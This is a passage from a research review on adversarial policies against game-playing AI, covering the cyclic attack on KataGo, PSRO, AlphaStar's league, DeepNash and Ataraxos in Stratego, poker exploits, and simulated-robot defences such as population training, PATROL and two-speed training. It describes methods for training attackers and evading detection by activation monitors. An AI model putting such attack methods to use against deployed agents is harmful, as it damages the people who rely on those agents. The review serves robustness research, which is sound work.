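All these proofs give weaker guarantees when neural networks are used. A table stores each decision separately, so correcting one entry leaves the others unchanged, but a network that learns to handle one ring may not improve on the next and may get worse at something else. McAleer and colleagues say that their convergence guarantee may not apply once networks replace exact calculations. DeepNash also only approximates the procedure in the proof. It changes the reference after a fixed number of training steps, whether or not the policies have fully converged.

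### What a population is for in Go

A perfect Go player needs no randomness, so a population has a different purpose in Go than in rock-paper-scissors. In a population of KataGo, the cyclic adversary and a competent amateur, the adversary beats KataGo in 97% of games. If the amateur always beats the adversary and KataGo always beats the amateur, the solution of the payoff table is to play as KataGo 34% of the time, as the adversary 34% and as the amateur 32%.

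No member of the population can exploit this mixture, but nobody would want to use it as a Go program. The mixture is useful for training because playing against it rewards a network for learning to beat all three players. No strategy beats all three moves in rock-paper-scissors, but a Go network can beat all three of these players by playing like KataGo while protecting its rings as the amateur would.

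Mixing alone would protect a program much less. Suppose one network handles rings but loses to the gift attack, and another does the reverse. A program that picks one of them at random before each game is vulnerable to each attack in only half its games. But the opponent sees every move, so it may work out which network it faces and choose the attack that beats it. If both networks misjudge rings, picking at random doesn't help. A population therefore helps in Go mainly by producing rare positions for a single network to learn from, which is also the aim of adversarial retraining.

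### Comparison with the nine rounds of retraining

Iterated retraining resembles PSRO in that both alternate between finding an attack and learning to beat it. Tseng and colleagues trained each adversary against the newest victim, whereas PSRO would keep all the earlier victims and adversaries, solve their payoff table, and train against the resulting mixture.

PSRO might not have changed much. Each victim usually beat all the earlier adversaries, and each adversary usually beat all the earlier victims. If the players had been going round in circles, old adversaries would have started to beat new victims again. The solution of a table of results like this puts most of its weight on the newest strategies, so PSRO would have trained against nearly the same opponents. Rounds 5, 6 and 8 are possible exceptions, because their adversaries were weak and an earlier attack might have deserved more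 weight.

The victims' training data kept the games against earlier adversaries, so it also provided some of the memory that PSRO gets from its population. The experiment lacked variety, which basic PSRO doesn't ensure either, because it adds whatever strategy the training run finds. An attacker that starts from a ring specialist will probably find another ring. Starting each attacker from a different point might help more than changing the mixture of opponents.

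### The cost of one best response

The published attacks give a rough estimate of the compute needed for PSRO's fourth step in Go. The nine adversaries in the retraining experiment, each starting from the previous one, took between 238 and 1,195 GPU-days each, with a mean of 568. The stalling adversary took less, at 211 GPU-days of further training from the original cyclic adversary.

The table below scales these figures up to 100 best responses, which is within the range Zhang and Sandholm mention for large games. For comparison, Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo's May 2024 network took 41,511 GPU-days to train.

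| Basis for the estimate | GPU-days for one response | GPU-days for 100 | Compared with KataGo's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalling adversary, further training only | 211 | 21,100 | 0.5 times |
| Mean of the nine rounds | 568 | 56,800 | 1.4 times |
| Original cyclic adversary, from scratch | 2,223 | 222,300 | 5.4 times |

The lowest estimate is probably too low, because the stalling adversary rarely wins against deep search. None of these attackers is likely to be an exact best response, and a more robust victim would presumably take more compute to attack. But some of the training runs were inefficient. Tseng and colleagues think they could have saved 420 of the 1,195 GPU-days in round 4 by starting directly against the final victim with little search.

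Filling in the payoff table should take less compute. A population of 100 has 4,950 pairs, so playing 200 games per pair would require about a million games, roughly as many as it took to train the original cyclic adversary, though deep search would increase the compute needed for each game. Researchers are still working to make both steps more efficient. *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to remove the games played to fill in the table, and *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to reduce the experience needed to train the responses.

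At the mean cost per round, 100 rounds would be expensive, but an organisation that could afford to train KataGo from scratch could afford them. It is much less certain that 100 rounds would be enough, since nine did not exhaust even the attacks that use rings.

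## Population and equilibrium methods measured in other games

Developers of programs for other games have trained them against large populations of attackers or used learning rules that aim for an equilibrium. Several of these programs now beat the best human players, but a program that strong can still be easy to exploit, as attacks on KataGo showed. Published tests rarely include an attacker trained against the finished program.

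### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time on a map that each can only partly see. In 2019, DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the highest human league. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe how they trained it in a "league". Like PSRO, the league keeps a growing population of frozen players and trains new ones against mixtures of them. It also gives different players different targets:

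- Main agents are the players meant for use, one for each of the game's three races. They spend 35% of their games on self-play and 50% on past players from the whole league. The remaining 15% are against older main agents they can no longer beat and past exploiters.
- Main exploiters train only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters train against every player in the league, to find weaknesses that all of them share.

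When an exploiter wins more than 70% of its games against its targets, or its time runs out, a frozen copy of it joins the league. A main exploiter then restarts from a network that imitates human players, and a league exploiter does so a quarter of the time. These restarts encourage variety. In the nine rounds of Go retraining, by contrast, each adversary continued from the previous one.

Main agents meet their hardest opponents most often. A main agent that wins a share $x_B$ of its games against past player $B$ meets that player with probability proportional to

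$$(1-x_B)^p$$

where $p$ is a positive constant. With $p=2$, an opponent that the agent beats 30% of the time comes up 49 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. If the agent met all past players equally often, it could almost ignore a single effective exploit among hundreds of harmless strategies.

The league trained 12 agents in parallel for 44 days, each on 32 Google TPUs, and produced almost 900 players. Nine of the 12 agents were exploiters, so about three-quarters of the computing went into looking for weaknesses.

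The finished AlphaStar agents placed above 99.8% of ranked human players on the official server. They played under anonymous accounts, which made it hard for opponents to study them. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games do not directly measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

They also ran smaller experiments, on one map and with one race, to see what the exploiters contributed:

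| Players in the league | Main agent's Elo rating against test players | League's result against other leagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| Main agents and both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

For the last column, Vinyals and colleagues played members of different leagues against one another, then calculated the expected result if each league chose its players in the best possible proportions. They call this a measure of exploitability, but it covers only exploits that some league had already found. It also applies to a mixture of players, while a human opponent on the server faced a single agent.

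The test players used to compute the Elo ratings were also frozen. They included 17 agents that each followed a chosen strategy, such as an early attack with flying units, and 40 players from a full league run. The table therefore shows that exploiters help against a wide range of fixed attacks.

In another comparison, agents trained by plain self-play had almost the same rating as agents that also played against past opponents (1,519 compared with 1,540), but the rating hid a weakness. Their win rate against the past version they did worst against averaged 46%, compared with 71% for the other agents.

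The best evidence that AlphaStar became harder to attack comes from the main exploiters, which were repeatedly restarted as new attackers and trained against the latest main agents. Their results got worse as the league went on. However, the main agents were still learning during these attacks, whereas KataGo's adversaries attacked a fixed program. Vinyals and colleagues do not report training an attacker against the final, frozen agents.

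In StarCraft, about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles included at least one exploiter, an agent trained to find weaknesses in other agents, but only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, so a tournament among main agents alone would have made the game look almost transitive. Similarly, KataGo's steady improvement against its own earlier versions in Go gave no sign that a weak player could beat it.

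MAESTRO, a later population method, also varies the game's levels. It pairs past opponents with levels on which the learner does badly against them (Samvelyan, 2024, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*). The tests used laser tag and car racing, and the opponents included specialists trained directly on the test levels but not specifically to beat MAESTRO's agent.

### DeepNash in Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and then tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's rank usually stays hidden until it fights. DeepNash learned the game with regularised Nash dynamics and does not search during play. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on the Gravon server. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight existing programs.

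Perolat and colleagues describe DeepNash as close to a Nash equilibrium and robust against opponents that try to exploit it. They do not report its exploitability, and they say estimating a best response during training is computationally intractable in Stratego. Their claim is therefore based on the theory behind the learning rule and on results against opponents that had not trained to beat DeepNash.

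The team did find one exploitable habit. The network gave a small probability to obvious blunders, so an opponent could avoid fights, shuffle pieces back and forth and wait for one. If each move had a 0.1% chance of being a blunder, the chance of at least one in 1,000 moves would be

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%$$

Shuffling pieces would not beat a competent human, so this tactic resembles an adversarial policy. To counter it, the team discarded moves with a probability below 3% and rounded the other probabilities.

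DeepNash also uses hand-written checks. One looks two moves ahead and removes any move that seems to be a mistake even if the hidden pieces are as favourable as possible. Another tracks what each player could have deduced from earlier moves. These checks seemed to prevent mistakes against people, but they did not significantly improve DeepNash's results against a copy of itself without them. The problem had not shown up in games between copies, just as KataGo's weakness with rings does not.

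In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) argue that the Gravon games were an easy test. Most strong players had left the site by then. DeepNash's opponents also did not know that they were playing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a trick that would work repeatedly.

At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, a win rate of 68%, down from 84% on Gravon. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met. Stronger opponents could explain the drop even if none found a particular weakness. When Sokota and colleagues asked to test their program against DeepNash, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked, which also rules out training an attacker against it now.

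### A stronger Stratego program

Ataraxos, a program by Sokota and colleagues, learns through self-play with a penalty that keeps its moves varied. The penalty starts strong and weakens during training. The researchers found that weakening it too quickly made the program predictable and often easy to exploit. Training cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash.

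Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, winning 15, losing 1 and drawing 4. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, received $100 for each win and had three weeks to prepare between games. These conditions tested exploitability much better than anonymous games on a server would. But 20 games is very few compared with the roughly one million the cyclic adversary needed to learn to beat KataGo.

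During play, Ataraxos guesses the opponent's hidden pieces, plays out possible continuations with its own network on both sides, and adjusts its move probabilities based on the results. This search raised its rating from 2,095 to 2,218. A penalty limits how far the search can move from the network's original policy. Without the penalty, the rating fell to 1,733, far below its rating with no search. The team attributes the drop to the search adapting to quirks of its own network that other opponents do not share. KataGo's search also predicts opponents' moves with its own network, although in Go it can see the whole board.

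Search can also make a program harder to exploit in games with hidden information. *Student of Games* (2021) tested a program that combines self-play with search on a tiny form of poker and a small map of Scotland Yard, a board game in which detectives chase a hidden fugitive. Earlier searches can affect later ones, so the team ran the program at every point in the game, in order, and then measured how exploitable the resulting strategy was. Exploitability fell with more training and with more search.

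Barrage, a short form of Stratego with eight pieces per side, allows a rough comparison with PSRO. *Pipeline PSRO*, by McAleer, Lanier and colleagues, adapted PSRO for large games. According to Perolat and colleagues, the adapted method won at most 81% of its games against hand-written Barrage programs and did not play top humans.

A Barrage version of Ataraxos beat three of the four top-ranked human players. Without search, it beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws. With search, it beat him by 31 to 14, with 5 draws. He had already played 50 games against the version without search, which arranged its pieces in the same way, but any weakness he found in those games was not enough for him to win the second match.

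### Exact exploitability in five small games

An agent that gets strong results against people might still do much worse against an ideal opponent. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, using games small enough to calculate the exact best response.

One game was Liar's Dice, in which players bid on the total number of dice showing a given face while seeing only their own. The other four were versions of tic-tac-toe and 3-by-3 Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. A player who picks an occupied cell chooses again or, in the "abrupt" versions, loses the turn. The games have between 6 million and 27 million information states (situations a player can tell apart). Earlier papers on these methods had mostly calculated exact exploitability for a tiny poker game with 936 information states.

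The study compared seven learning methods:

- PSRO
- Neural fictitious self-play, a version of fictitious play that uses neural networks
- ESCHER, a neural-network method based on counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR)
- Regularised Nash dynamics, the rule behind DeepNash
- Three ordinary policy-gradient methods, called PPO, PPG and MMD

A policy-gradient method makes a move more likely if that move led to better results than expected. The three policy-gradient methods in the study also reward varied play and limit how much the policy can change at once.

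Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings for each method in each game, with three runs per setting, for a total of 5,250 runs. They then ran the five best settings for each method and game ten more times each, adding 1,750 runs. Every run lasted ten million steps.

The three policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability and were roughly equal. Regularised Nash dynamics and neural fictitious self-play sometimes matched them but usually did worse. PSRO was mostly uncompetitive, and ESCHER did badly in every game. Matches between the trained players gave a similar ranking.

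Default settings help explain why researchers had thought ordinary policy gradients failed in such games. These methods worked best when the weight on varied play was between 0.05 and 0.2, but common software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 by default. Even with good settings, the resulting players were not close to perfect. In a separate check, MMD had an estimated exploitability of about 0.14 in hidden tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt hidden Hex.

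Rudolph and colleagues acknowledge limits to their comparison. Four of their five games are similar, and they tested only the original version of PSRO, which has dozens of variants. Preliminary runs suggested that all the methods would keep improving after ten million steps. This matters particularly for PSRO, which has to divide its training among many best responses.

A follow-up in a larger game supports the case for ordinary policy gradients. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used plain policy-gradient self-play to train a program for an online strategy game with hidden information. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, it beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. These matches do not measure how exploitable the program is.

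### When fictitious play works well

Rudolph and colleagues also solved the four board games with older methods that use tables instead of neural networks. The figures below are exploitabilities after 512 rounds. Discounted CFR is a version of CFR that gives less weight to early rounds.

| Game | Value to the first player | Fictitious play | Discounted CFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Hex | 1.00 | 0.0000002 | 0.0000004 |
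| Abrupt hidden Hex | 0.38 | 0.193 | 0.0010 |
| Hidden tic-tac-toe | 0.67 | 0.102 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt hidden tic-tac-toe | 0.55 | 0.287 | 0.0004 |

Fictitious play solved hidden Hex, but in the last three games it was still about 190 to 800 times as exploitable as discounted CFR, even though it had found an exact best response in every round.

The games' values may explain this. None of these games involves dice or cards, so if both players' moves were predictable, the result would always be a win, a loss or a draw, worth 1, −1 or 0. A value such as 0.38 is possible only if perfect play involves randomness. But in hidden Hex the first player can force a win with a fixed plan, so fictitious play only had to find good moves and didn't have to work out how often to play each one.

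PSRO's few successes also came in hidden Hex, where it found an exact equilibrium under several settings, but only in some runs. Optimal play in Go does not require randomness either, so PSRO's poor results in the other games may understate how well it would do in Go.

### Attacks on poker programs

Poker is the main large game in which researchers have built attackers to test programs that approximate an equilibrium. The usual method, local best response, estimates at each decision which hands the program could hold, given how the program has bet so far. It then chooses the action that would do best if both players only checked or called for the rest of the hand.

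A player who folds every hand of two-player poker loses an average of 0.75 big blinds per hand, because one player must bet a big blind and the other half of one, and they swap roles after each hand. The poker program Slumbot lost more than this to local best response when the attacker could choose suitable bets, as did a reconstruction of Slumbot against the attacker that Timbers and colleagues trained.

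Slumbot approximates an equilibrium for a simplified version of poker that treats similar hands alike and allows only some bet sizes. The attackers exploited the differences between the simplified game and the real one. A neural network creates a similar gap if it treats two Go positions alike when they need different moves, even if its training has converged.

Local best response did not beat every program. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) tested it on a poker program that recalculates its strategy during each hand, and the attacker lost money. This suggests that recalculating helps, but local best response looks only a short way ahead, so a better attacker might still have won.

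### Puzzles and prepared positions

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy and colleagues (2023) tested whether a population of chess players can make up for the weaknesses of a single player. They trained a team of AlphaZero players with a reward for playing differently from one another. As a group, the players solved about twice as many difficult puzzles as a single AlphaZero. Some of the puzzles were artificial positions designed to confuse chess programs.

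This shows that varied training can produce players with different blind spots, but the puzzles are fixed, and an attacker can look for positions that all the members misjudge. A group can also get credit for a puzzle when only one member solves it. In a real game, the program has to choose which member's move to play without a known answer to check it against, and an attacker could exploit the way it chooses.

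Searching for new positions is a more demanding test than using a fixed set. Samvelyan also searched for weaknesses in TiZero, a program that plays a football video game, by dividing the pitch into 160 cells and looking in each for situations where another player would do much better than TiZero. One weakness involved the offside rule. As with the prepared ring positions in Go, a real opponent would still have to bring these situations about during a game.

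### What may carry over to Go

Much of the difficulty in poker and Stratego comes from deciding how often to make each move. A poker player who bets only with strong hands reveals them by betting, while one who bluffs too often is easy to exploit. Sokota and colleagues point out that the value of a move in such games depends partly on what the player would have done with other hidden cards or pieces. In Go, the right move is one that leads to the best position.

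Exact measurements come from games small enough for a training run to return to important situations many times, so they are weak evidence of whether a method would help KataGo in positions that self-play almost never reaches. Rudolph and colleagues similarly criticise even smaller test games for rewarding precise play in a few familiar situations. In a large game, a program has to play well in a vast number of situations it has never seen.

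AlphaStar is a better guide in this respect, because StarCraft is also far too large to explore fully and the league's exploiters looked for unfamiliar strategies. But the league relied heavily on human games for variety. In the smaller experiments, an agent trained without human data had a rating of 149, compared with 1,540 for one that used human data in every available way.

Human games may be less useful for finding attacks in Go. Ju and colleagues trained a convolutional network on human games, and it still usually lost to the cyclic adversary when play started from prepared ring positions. Exploiters that began by imitating human players would start with varied styles, but might still need long training to discover rings.

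Tseng and colleagues did not test a league in Go. A direct test would train KataGo against several exploiters with different starting points, then freeze KataGo and train an attacker from outside the league against it.

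## Defences tested in simulated robot contests

Studying contests between simulated robots takes far less computing power than studying StarCraft or Go. Training an attacker can take as little as eight hours on four processor cores, so researchers can test a proposed defence against newly trained attackers. However, the victims are much weaker players than KataGo, which makes the results harder to apply to Go.

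### Opponents that win by falling over

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, introduced this kind of attack using four two-player games in a physics simulator. Each player controls the joints of a simulated body. It senses the position and speed of its own joints and the forces on them, and it sees the position of its opponent's joints. The games are:

- You Shall Not Pass, in which a runner tries to get past a blocker to a finish line
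- Kick and Defend, a football penalty
- Sumo Humans, in which a player wins by staying on its feet after the other has fallen
- Sumo Ants, the same contest between four-legged bodies

Another team had trained the victim players through self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Gleave's team trained each adversary for 20 million steps and rewarded it only for winning.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of its games as the blocker, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. The adversary stays on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without the two touching. In Sumo Humans, the adversary would lose by lying down, so it kneels in the centre of the arena. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of games, less than normal opponents did.

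Nobody seems to have compared these victims with human players, but some are clearly poor at their task. In Kick and Defend, a goalkeeper that moved at random or not at all won as many as 30% to 50% of penalties, whereas a competent person would rarely miss against a motionless goalkeeper. In the other games, random or motionless opponents won less than 1% of the time. Most victims can therefore cope with strange behaviour in general, and the adversaries win by using particular postures that disrupt the victims' play.

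### Hiding the opponent

Gleave and colleagues tested whether the victim was reacting to what it saw by replacing its view of the opponent with a fixed, typical starting position. In You Shall Not Pass, this "masked" runner won 99% of its games against the adversary that had beaten the normal runner 86% of the time. However, the masked runner did worse against the normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%.

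Masking has only been tested against a fixed adversary. A new adversary trained against a masked runner would probably get in its way instead of trying to confuse it, as one did after the team retrained the runner on games against the original adversary. Retraining cut the original adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the new one won at least as often as the original had, by lying on the ground and tripping the runner. A masked runner seems even easier to trip because it can't see its opponent. Masking isn't an option in Go, because a program can't choose a sensible move without seeing the opponent's stones.

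The adversary also produced unusual activity inside the victim's network. The team fitted a statistical model to the network's activations from games against a normal opponent. Activations from games against the adversary were even less likely under this model than those from games against an opponent that moved at random. A monitor might therefore detect the attack, but the team did not build one.

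### Training against a population

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested whether a victim becomes more robust if it trains against many opponents instead of a copy of itself. The opponents all have the same design and are all trained to beat the victim, so they differ only in their random starting weights. Training alternates between the victim and the opponents. Each opponent trains for as many time steps as the victim, so with $n$ opponents the total is $n+1$ times the victim's training. AlphaStar's league is much more elaborate and gives its players different targets.

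The researchers used two games simpler than the robot contests. In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam. In Simple Push, a defender knows which of two landmarks is the real target, and an aggressor has to work it out from the defender's movements. The original attack did not work in Simple Push until the researchers added a channel through which the players could send each other meaningless signals. A perfect player would ignore the channel, but an adversary can use it to confuse an imperfect one.

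In each setting, the researchers trained five victims for 25 million steps, then trained three new attackers against each victim for up to 50 million steps. In Laser Tag, attackers needed an average of fewer than 15 million steps to overtake victims trained through self-play. The researchers also trained victims against populations of 20, 40, 60 and 80 opponents. Larger populations generally delayed the attackers more, and attackers needed almost twice as many steps to overtake victims trained against 80 opponents as those trained through self-play.

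Training with 80 opponents to get this protection takes 81 times as much computing as training the victim alone, or about 2 billion steps in total. The attacker's computing as a share of the victim's therefore falls from just under 60% to less than 1.5%, so the defended victim is less robust by the relative measure that Tseng and colleagues use for Go.

The advantage over self-play also did not last. Attackers that kept training eventually beat the population-trained victims on average, but their average results against self-play victims got worse after 20 million steps. The self-play victims varied widely, and some were robust without any defence. Czempin and Gleave suspect that training an attacker against self-play victims is less stable. If so, the attackers' poor later results don't show that those victims are safe.

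The defence worked better in Simple Push. After 25 million steps, attackers scored almost twice as much against the self-play aggressor as its training partner had. Against victims trained with a population, they scored only about as much as the victims' own training opponents. By 50 million steps, the attackers slightly outperformed those opponents. Training with two opponents worked as well as training with 16, so the defence only tripled the amount of training needed.

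Czempin and Gleave suggest that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows, and that Simple Push has only a handful. The weakness in Simple Push may also have been unusually easy to remove, since it depended on a channel that the victim could safely learn to ignore. They argue that the extra training may be acceptable if the defender has plenty of computing power or can limit how often outsiders play against the victim, which isn't possible for a downloadable program like KataGo.

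### PATROL

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, aim directly for a Nash equilibrium. Their method keeps $K$ pairs of players, each with one player for each side of the game. Every round of training has three steps:

1. For each player, find the member of the opposing group that does best against it.
2. Train the player against that opponent for a while, using an ordinary policy-gradient method.
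3. Update the network that estimates how well each side is doing.

At the end, the groups play each other, and the method outputs the strongest player for each side. PSRO instead keeps its old strategies and trains against a mixture of them.

Guo and colleagues present a proof that the result $(\hat\sigma,\hat\tau)$ is close to an equilibrium. For the first player, this means that

$$u(\hat\sigma,\tau)\;\ge\;u(\hat\sigma,\hat\tau)-\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every opponent }\tau$$

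where $u$ is the first player's average payoff and $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the method collects more games. The guaranteed result need not be a good one. When PATROL's two players met in You Shall Not Pass, the first won only 24% of the games, so a win rate of about 24% is the most that player could be guaranteed.

The proof requires a smooth payoff function and learning steps within certain limits. It also assumes that $K$ is large enough for the group's strongest opponent to be the strongest that exists. This assumption removes most of the problem, because an adversarial policy is an opponent that ordinary training fails to produce. The experiments used $K=2$. Guo and colleagues present the theorem as covering non-concave games, but one step of the proof relies on an inequality that holds for concave functions and not in general.

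The experimental results are more persuasive than the proof. In seven tiny games with known equilibria, PATROL found the equilibrium every time, while versions of self-play and fictitious play usually did not converge. The team then trained players for the four robot contests, a simulated game of table tennis and StarCraft II. They attacked these players with newly trained adversaries, using both Gleave's method and a stronger one that also rewards the adversary for changing the victim's actions. Adversaries generally won less often against PATROL than against self-play, except in Sumo Ants, where attacks rarely work and the difference was unclear. Training with PATROL took 41.5 hours in You Shall Not Pass, compared with 24 for self-play.

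The adversaries also won less often against PATROL's players than those players' own training partners did. This means the adversaries had not found the best response, since an attacker could do as well as the training partner by playing the same way. A better attack might therefore do more damage than these tests suggest, although Guo and colleagues take the result as confirmation of the guarantee. The same attack methods beat self-play victims more often than those victims' training partners did, so PATROL at least made the victims harder to attack.

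Some of the improvement may come from generally better play, because a stronger player usually loses less often to a mediocre attacker, even if it has the same kind of weakness. In Sumo Humans, the standard players from the earlier work won 14% and 21% of their games against PATROL's two players, compared with 26% and 52% against players trained through self-play.

### Slowing down the victim's learning

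Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, consider attackers with only partial control of the opposing player, as when someone hijacks a robot but sometimes loses control of it. At each step the opponent follows the adversarial policy $\tilde\pi$ with probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise its ordinary policy $\hat\pi$:

$$\pi = (1-\epsilon)\,\hat\pi+\epsilon\,\tilde\pi$$

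They call $\epsilon$ the attack budget. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value, the attack can change the victim's total reward by at most

$$\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

A small budget therefore limits the damage in theory, but the bound is loose in long games. With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is $20{,}000\,\epsilon$, while the victim's total reward can never exceed 100, so the bound is useful only if the attacker controls fewer than one step in 200.

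Partial control also makes an attack harder to notice. In RoboSumo, a contest between many-legged robots, an adversary with a budget of 0.2 won as often as one with full control but kept the victim's observations much closer to normal. A monitor that looks for unusual observations or activations might miss it.

One defence trains the victim and the adversary at different speeds. After each small change to the victim, the adversary trains until it is a best response before the victim changes again. In rock-paper-scissors, a victim that switches completely to the best reply each time will cycle through the three options. If it shifts only slightly each time, it moves towards playing each option a third of the time, because it always learns from the opponent that currently does best against it. This resembles a leader-follower game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds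 to it. A version that needs less compute updates both players continuously but gives the adversary a much higher learning rate.

Liu and colleagues prove that for any attack budget, including full control, the victims $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_T$ produced during training satisfy

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{expl}(\pi_t)\;\le\;\min_{\pi}\,\mathrm{expl}(\pi)+\delta$$

On average, the victims are within $\delta$ of the most robust policy possible. For the version that needs less computation, the proof uses a victim learning rate proportional to $\delta^8$ and an adversary learning rate proportional to $\delta^4$. Ignoring constants, if $\delta=0.1$, the victim's learning rate is 10,000 times smaller than the adversary's.

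The proof assumes that each policy is a table with separate action probabilities for every situation. The number of rounds $T$ grows as a polynomial in the number of situations and in a "mismatch coefficient". This coefficient is roughly the largest value of $d(s)/\rho(s)$, where $d(s)$ measures how often play visits situation $s$ and $\rho(s)$ is the chance that a game starts there. If games always start from the same position, the coefficient is infinite and the theorem provides no guarantee.

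The team first experimented with Kuhn poker, a card game small enough for them to calculate exact best responses. The victim became least exploitable when it trained against an exact best response at every step, and training against an adversary that learned fast enough worked almost as well. In RoboSumo, the team trained victims for 30 million steps, then froze them and trained new attackers against them for 20 million steps. The table gives the attackers' scores, counting a win as 1 and a tie as ½.

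| Budget the victim trained against | Attack budget 0.3 | Attack budget 0.7 | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| 1.0 (full control) | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Training the victim against an attacker with full control cut the strongest attacker's score from 0.90 to 0.50. Two evenly matched players with identical bodies would also score 0.50, so this is about as good as a defence can get, provided the attacker was close to a best response. The result is more convincing because the same attack method worked very well on the undefended victim. Training against a much weaker attacker, with a budget of 0.3, gave less protection, and an attacker with full control still scored 0.71. The defended victims also did better than victims trained through self-play, fictitious play, or adversarial training at a single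 speed.

### Tests by later attackers

In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (October 2025) tested PATROL against a different kind of attacker, bystanders that take no direct part in the victim's task but interfere with it through the shared environment. For example, a car that isn't in a race can still cause a crash. The adversaries learn from a reward for damaging the victim or delaying its task.

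They tried the attack in StarCraft II and a driving simulator. Besides PATROL, they tested CAMP, a defence that uses random noise to protect a player from small changes to its observations.

| Defence | Task | Victim's success without attack | Victim's success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAMP | Driving through a junction | 82% | 44% |
| CAMP | StarCraft II, small map | 100% | 6% |
| PATROL | StarCraft II, small map | 98% | 82% |
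| PATROL, after attackers retrained in different numbers | StarCraft II, small map | 98% | 38% |

CAMP made little or no difference. The attack reduced undefended victims' success by 40% at the junction and 96% on the StarCraft map, and the drops with CAMP were about the same. This is expected because CAMP only covers small errors, and an adversary that moves a car or a soldier makes a large, real change to what the victim sees.

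PATROL worked well until the attackers retrained. Peng and colleagues argue that its guarantee holds only in a contest between two players with exactly opposed interests. They wrongly describe PATROL as a leader-follower game. Guo and colleagues designed it to seek a Nash equilibrium and left the leader-follower version to future work. The argument still holds, because equilibrium guarantees fail with more than two players.

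The fall from 82% to 38% could be due to the attackers' retraining or to the change in their number. Retraining a single attacker would have shown whether PATROL fails even in the two-player setting it was designed for. The 82% may also be too high, since Peng and colleagues say it rests on the assumption that the defender already knows the attacker. They also tried plain retraining against three fixed adversaries on a harder StarCraft map. The victim's success rate under attack rose from 0% to 80%, but its success rate without an attack fell from 95% to 35%.

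Attack methods for two-player contests have also improved since the tests of PATROL and two-speed training. *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write several possible reward functions for the adversary. The adversary trains briefly with each, and a second language model picks the one that worked best as a basis for the next attempt. In sumo, the rewards include bonuses for unbalancing the victim as well as for winning. The method then identifies moments when a random action would harm the victim most, and gives the adversary extra reward for disrupting the victim's decisions there. Jiang and colleagues report higher success rates than earlier attacks, so a defence that worked against an adversary rewarded only for winning might fail against this one.

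### How Go differs

A Go player chooses from at most 362 moves, including a pass, while a simulated robot sets the force on many joints at once. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a victim is more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of what the victim observes. They base this on attacks working better in Sumo Humans, where 24 numbers describe the opponent's joint positions, than in Sumo Ants, where 15 do. But a humanoid is also much easier to knock over than a four-legged robot, which could explain the difference. The attacks on KataGo show that having few moves to choose from does not protect a victim, because an adversary that places a hundred stones can still shape the board in a huge number of ways.

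KataGo also searches before it moves, unlike the robots. It has many moves in which to detect a threatened ring of stones, whereas a robot that misjudges its opponent falls over at once. The robot experiments therefore can't show whether a defence would fix the mistakes that remain after a search, which matter most in Go.

The simulated robots and KataGo also differ in strength, which makes them even harder to compare. Better training can improve every part of a mediocre robot's play, including its results against adversaries. KataGo already plays far better than any human, and getting stronger has not stopped it from losing to adversaries.

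Population training as Czempin and Gleave tested it looks unpromising for Go. It relies on random starting weights to produce opponents with different strategies, but even Go programs built by separate teams share the weakness with rings, so 80 opponents trained the same way probably would too.

Neither proof covers Go in practice. Guo and colleagues say their guarantee does not extend to turn-based games such as Go. The theorem by Liu and colleagues can in principle describe turn-taking, but it requires a table of positions and varied starting positions. Go has far too many positions for a table, and every normal game starts from an empty board. Starting some training games from other positions would add variety, and KataGo already does this with its prepared ring positions.

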